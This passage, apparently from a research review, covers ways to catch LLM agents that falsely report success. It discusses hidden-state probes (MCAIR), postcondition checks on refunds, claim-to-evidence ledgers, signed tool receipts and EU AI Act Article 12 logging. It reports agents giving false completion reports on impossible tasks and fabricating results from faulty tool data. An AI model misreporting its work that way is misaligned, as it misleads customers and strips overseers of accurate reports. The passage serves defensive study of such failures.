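The probe can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. When Xu and colleagues left all web-search tasks out of the training data for the Qwen3-8B probe, the probe's AUROC on those tasks was 0.498, no better than guessing. A small set of labelled web-search examples raised it to 0.84. Even on familiar tasks, the probe was sometimes wrong with high confidence. One agent had to find an ingredient in a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe estimated the risk of a false report at 0.04%.

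When the risk is high, MCAIR also prompts the agent to check its evidence and correct its report. The table gives the share of impossible tasks that ended in a false report.

| Model and instructions | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report problems | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B-it, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B-it, told to report problems | 37.7% | 14.0% |

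These reductions are large, but the experiment didn't include agents that received the same correction prompt regardless of risk, so we can't tell how much the probe contributed. The experiment also used only impossible tasks, so we can't tell whether a false alarm would make an agent deny a real success.

MCAIR needs a separate probe for each model and access to that model's hidden states. A shop that rents a model over the internet usually can't install MCAIR unless the provider supplies the necessary data. MCAIR also can't detect a refund that fails an hour after the agent finishes, because the hidden states predate the failure.

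### End-state checks

Only a check outside the agent can reveal such a failure. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana describe several ways a tool's reply can differ from its effect. For example, a web service may return HTTP 200, the standard code for success, after creating a refund but not sending the payment. A reply can also be correct when the outcome is wrong. If the agent enters order 1128 instead of 1182, the service may refund the wrong customer and correctly report that the refund succeeded.

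Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose checking a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true if the action worked. For the refund, it could be:

one refund exists **and** its order is 1182 **and** its amount is £40 **and** its status is "paid"

A check that only tests whether a refund was made would accept one for the wrong amount, such as £4. The check also has to take the order number from the customer's request. In one of the study's tasks, the postcondition compares an invoice with the details in the agent's call, so it wouldn't detect that the agent had entered the wrong invoice number. *Look Before You Leap* proposes checking the target before the agent acts, which could prevent a mistake that is hard to undo.

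Delayed effects, such as a payment that takes three days, are harder to check. Mansoor and colleagues therefore allow a check to return true, false or unknown. If the result is unknown, the shop can keep checking, which takes time and extra queries, or the agent can tell the customer that the refund is still pending.

Someone also has to write a postcondition for each kind of action. This is relatively easy for a refund but much harder for a task such as "resolve the complaint fairly", which no database entry can confirm.

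Mansoor and colleagues tested their method in 300 simulated runs with faults. It significantly reduced duplicate actions, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. But the comparison agents had instructions to retry without checking, so a more careful agent might have benefited less. The published algorithm also accepts a clear "success" reply without checking the postcondition, so it would miss a partial refund reported as complete. If the result is still unknown when the attempts run out, it returns "failure", even though the refund may have been issued.

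*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports that enforced verification almost eliminated silent failures when agents did computer-aided design tasks. A design is easier to check than a refund because software can measure it immediately.

### Ledgers of claims and evidence

An agent's closing message often contains several claims, and an end-state check may cover only one. A claim-to-evidence ledger links each claim to the record that supports it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that rejects a proposed claim unless it includes a suitable reference to its source. For the refund, a ledger might look like this:

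| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "I requested a £40 refund" | The recorded tool call | The agent made the request |
| "The service accepted it" | The tool's reply | The service sent that reply |
| "The customer has the money" | None | Nothing yet |
| "I made no other refunds" | All recorded tool calls | There were none in the record |

The last claim could still be false if the agent made another refund through a script.

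A record of an agent's work can also link a claim to the wrong evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that copies an agent's session records and arranges them in a graph, so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the files and tests behind it. Ordinary software extracts the records, but a language model groups them and decides which evidence supports which claim. Kim and colleagues advise reviewers to treat those links as interpretation. They demonstrate the system on one data-analysis session and one coding session, which doesn't show whether reviewers find more errors with it.

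*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes digitally signing a receipt for every tool call. If an agent claims that a search found five results but the receipt records three, software can detect the mismatch. The signature also reveals later changes to the receipt. But if a tool replies "accepted", the signed receipt proves only that the tool gave that reply. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that fabrication begins when an agent accepts faulty data without noticing the problem, and a receipt could accurately record the same faulty data.

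*Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports separately whether the records are intact and whether they support the claim. It also warns that receipts can retain sensitive information, so a shop would need to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

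The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for systems classified as high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I

Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

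Article 12 doesn't require anyone to check the records against outcomes, so a system could comply even if its logs showed "accepted" for an action that later failed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* interprets the law as requiring more than logs of system events when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Better records of how people and agents interact still wouldn't show whether a payment arrived. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on plans for monitoring systems after release. That guidance could recommend comparing a sample of logs with actual outcomes.
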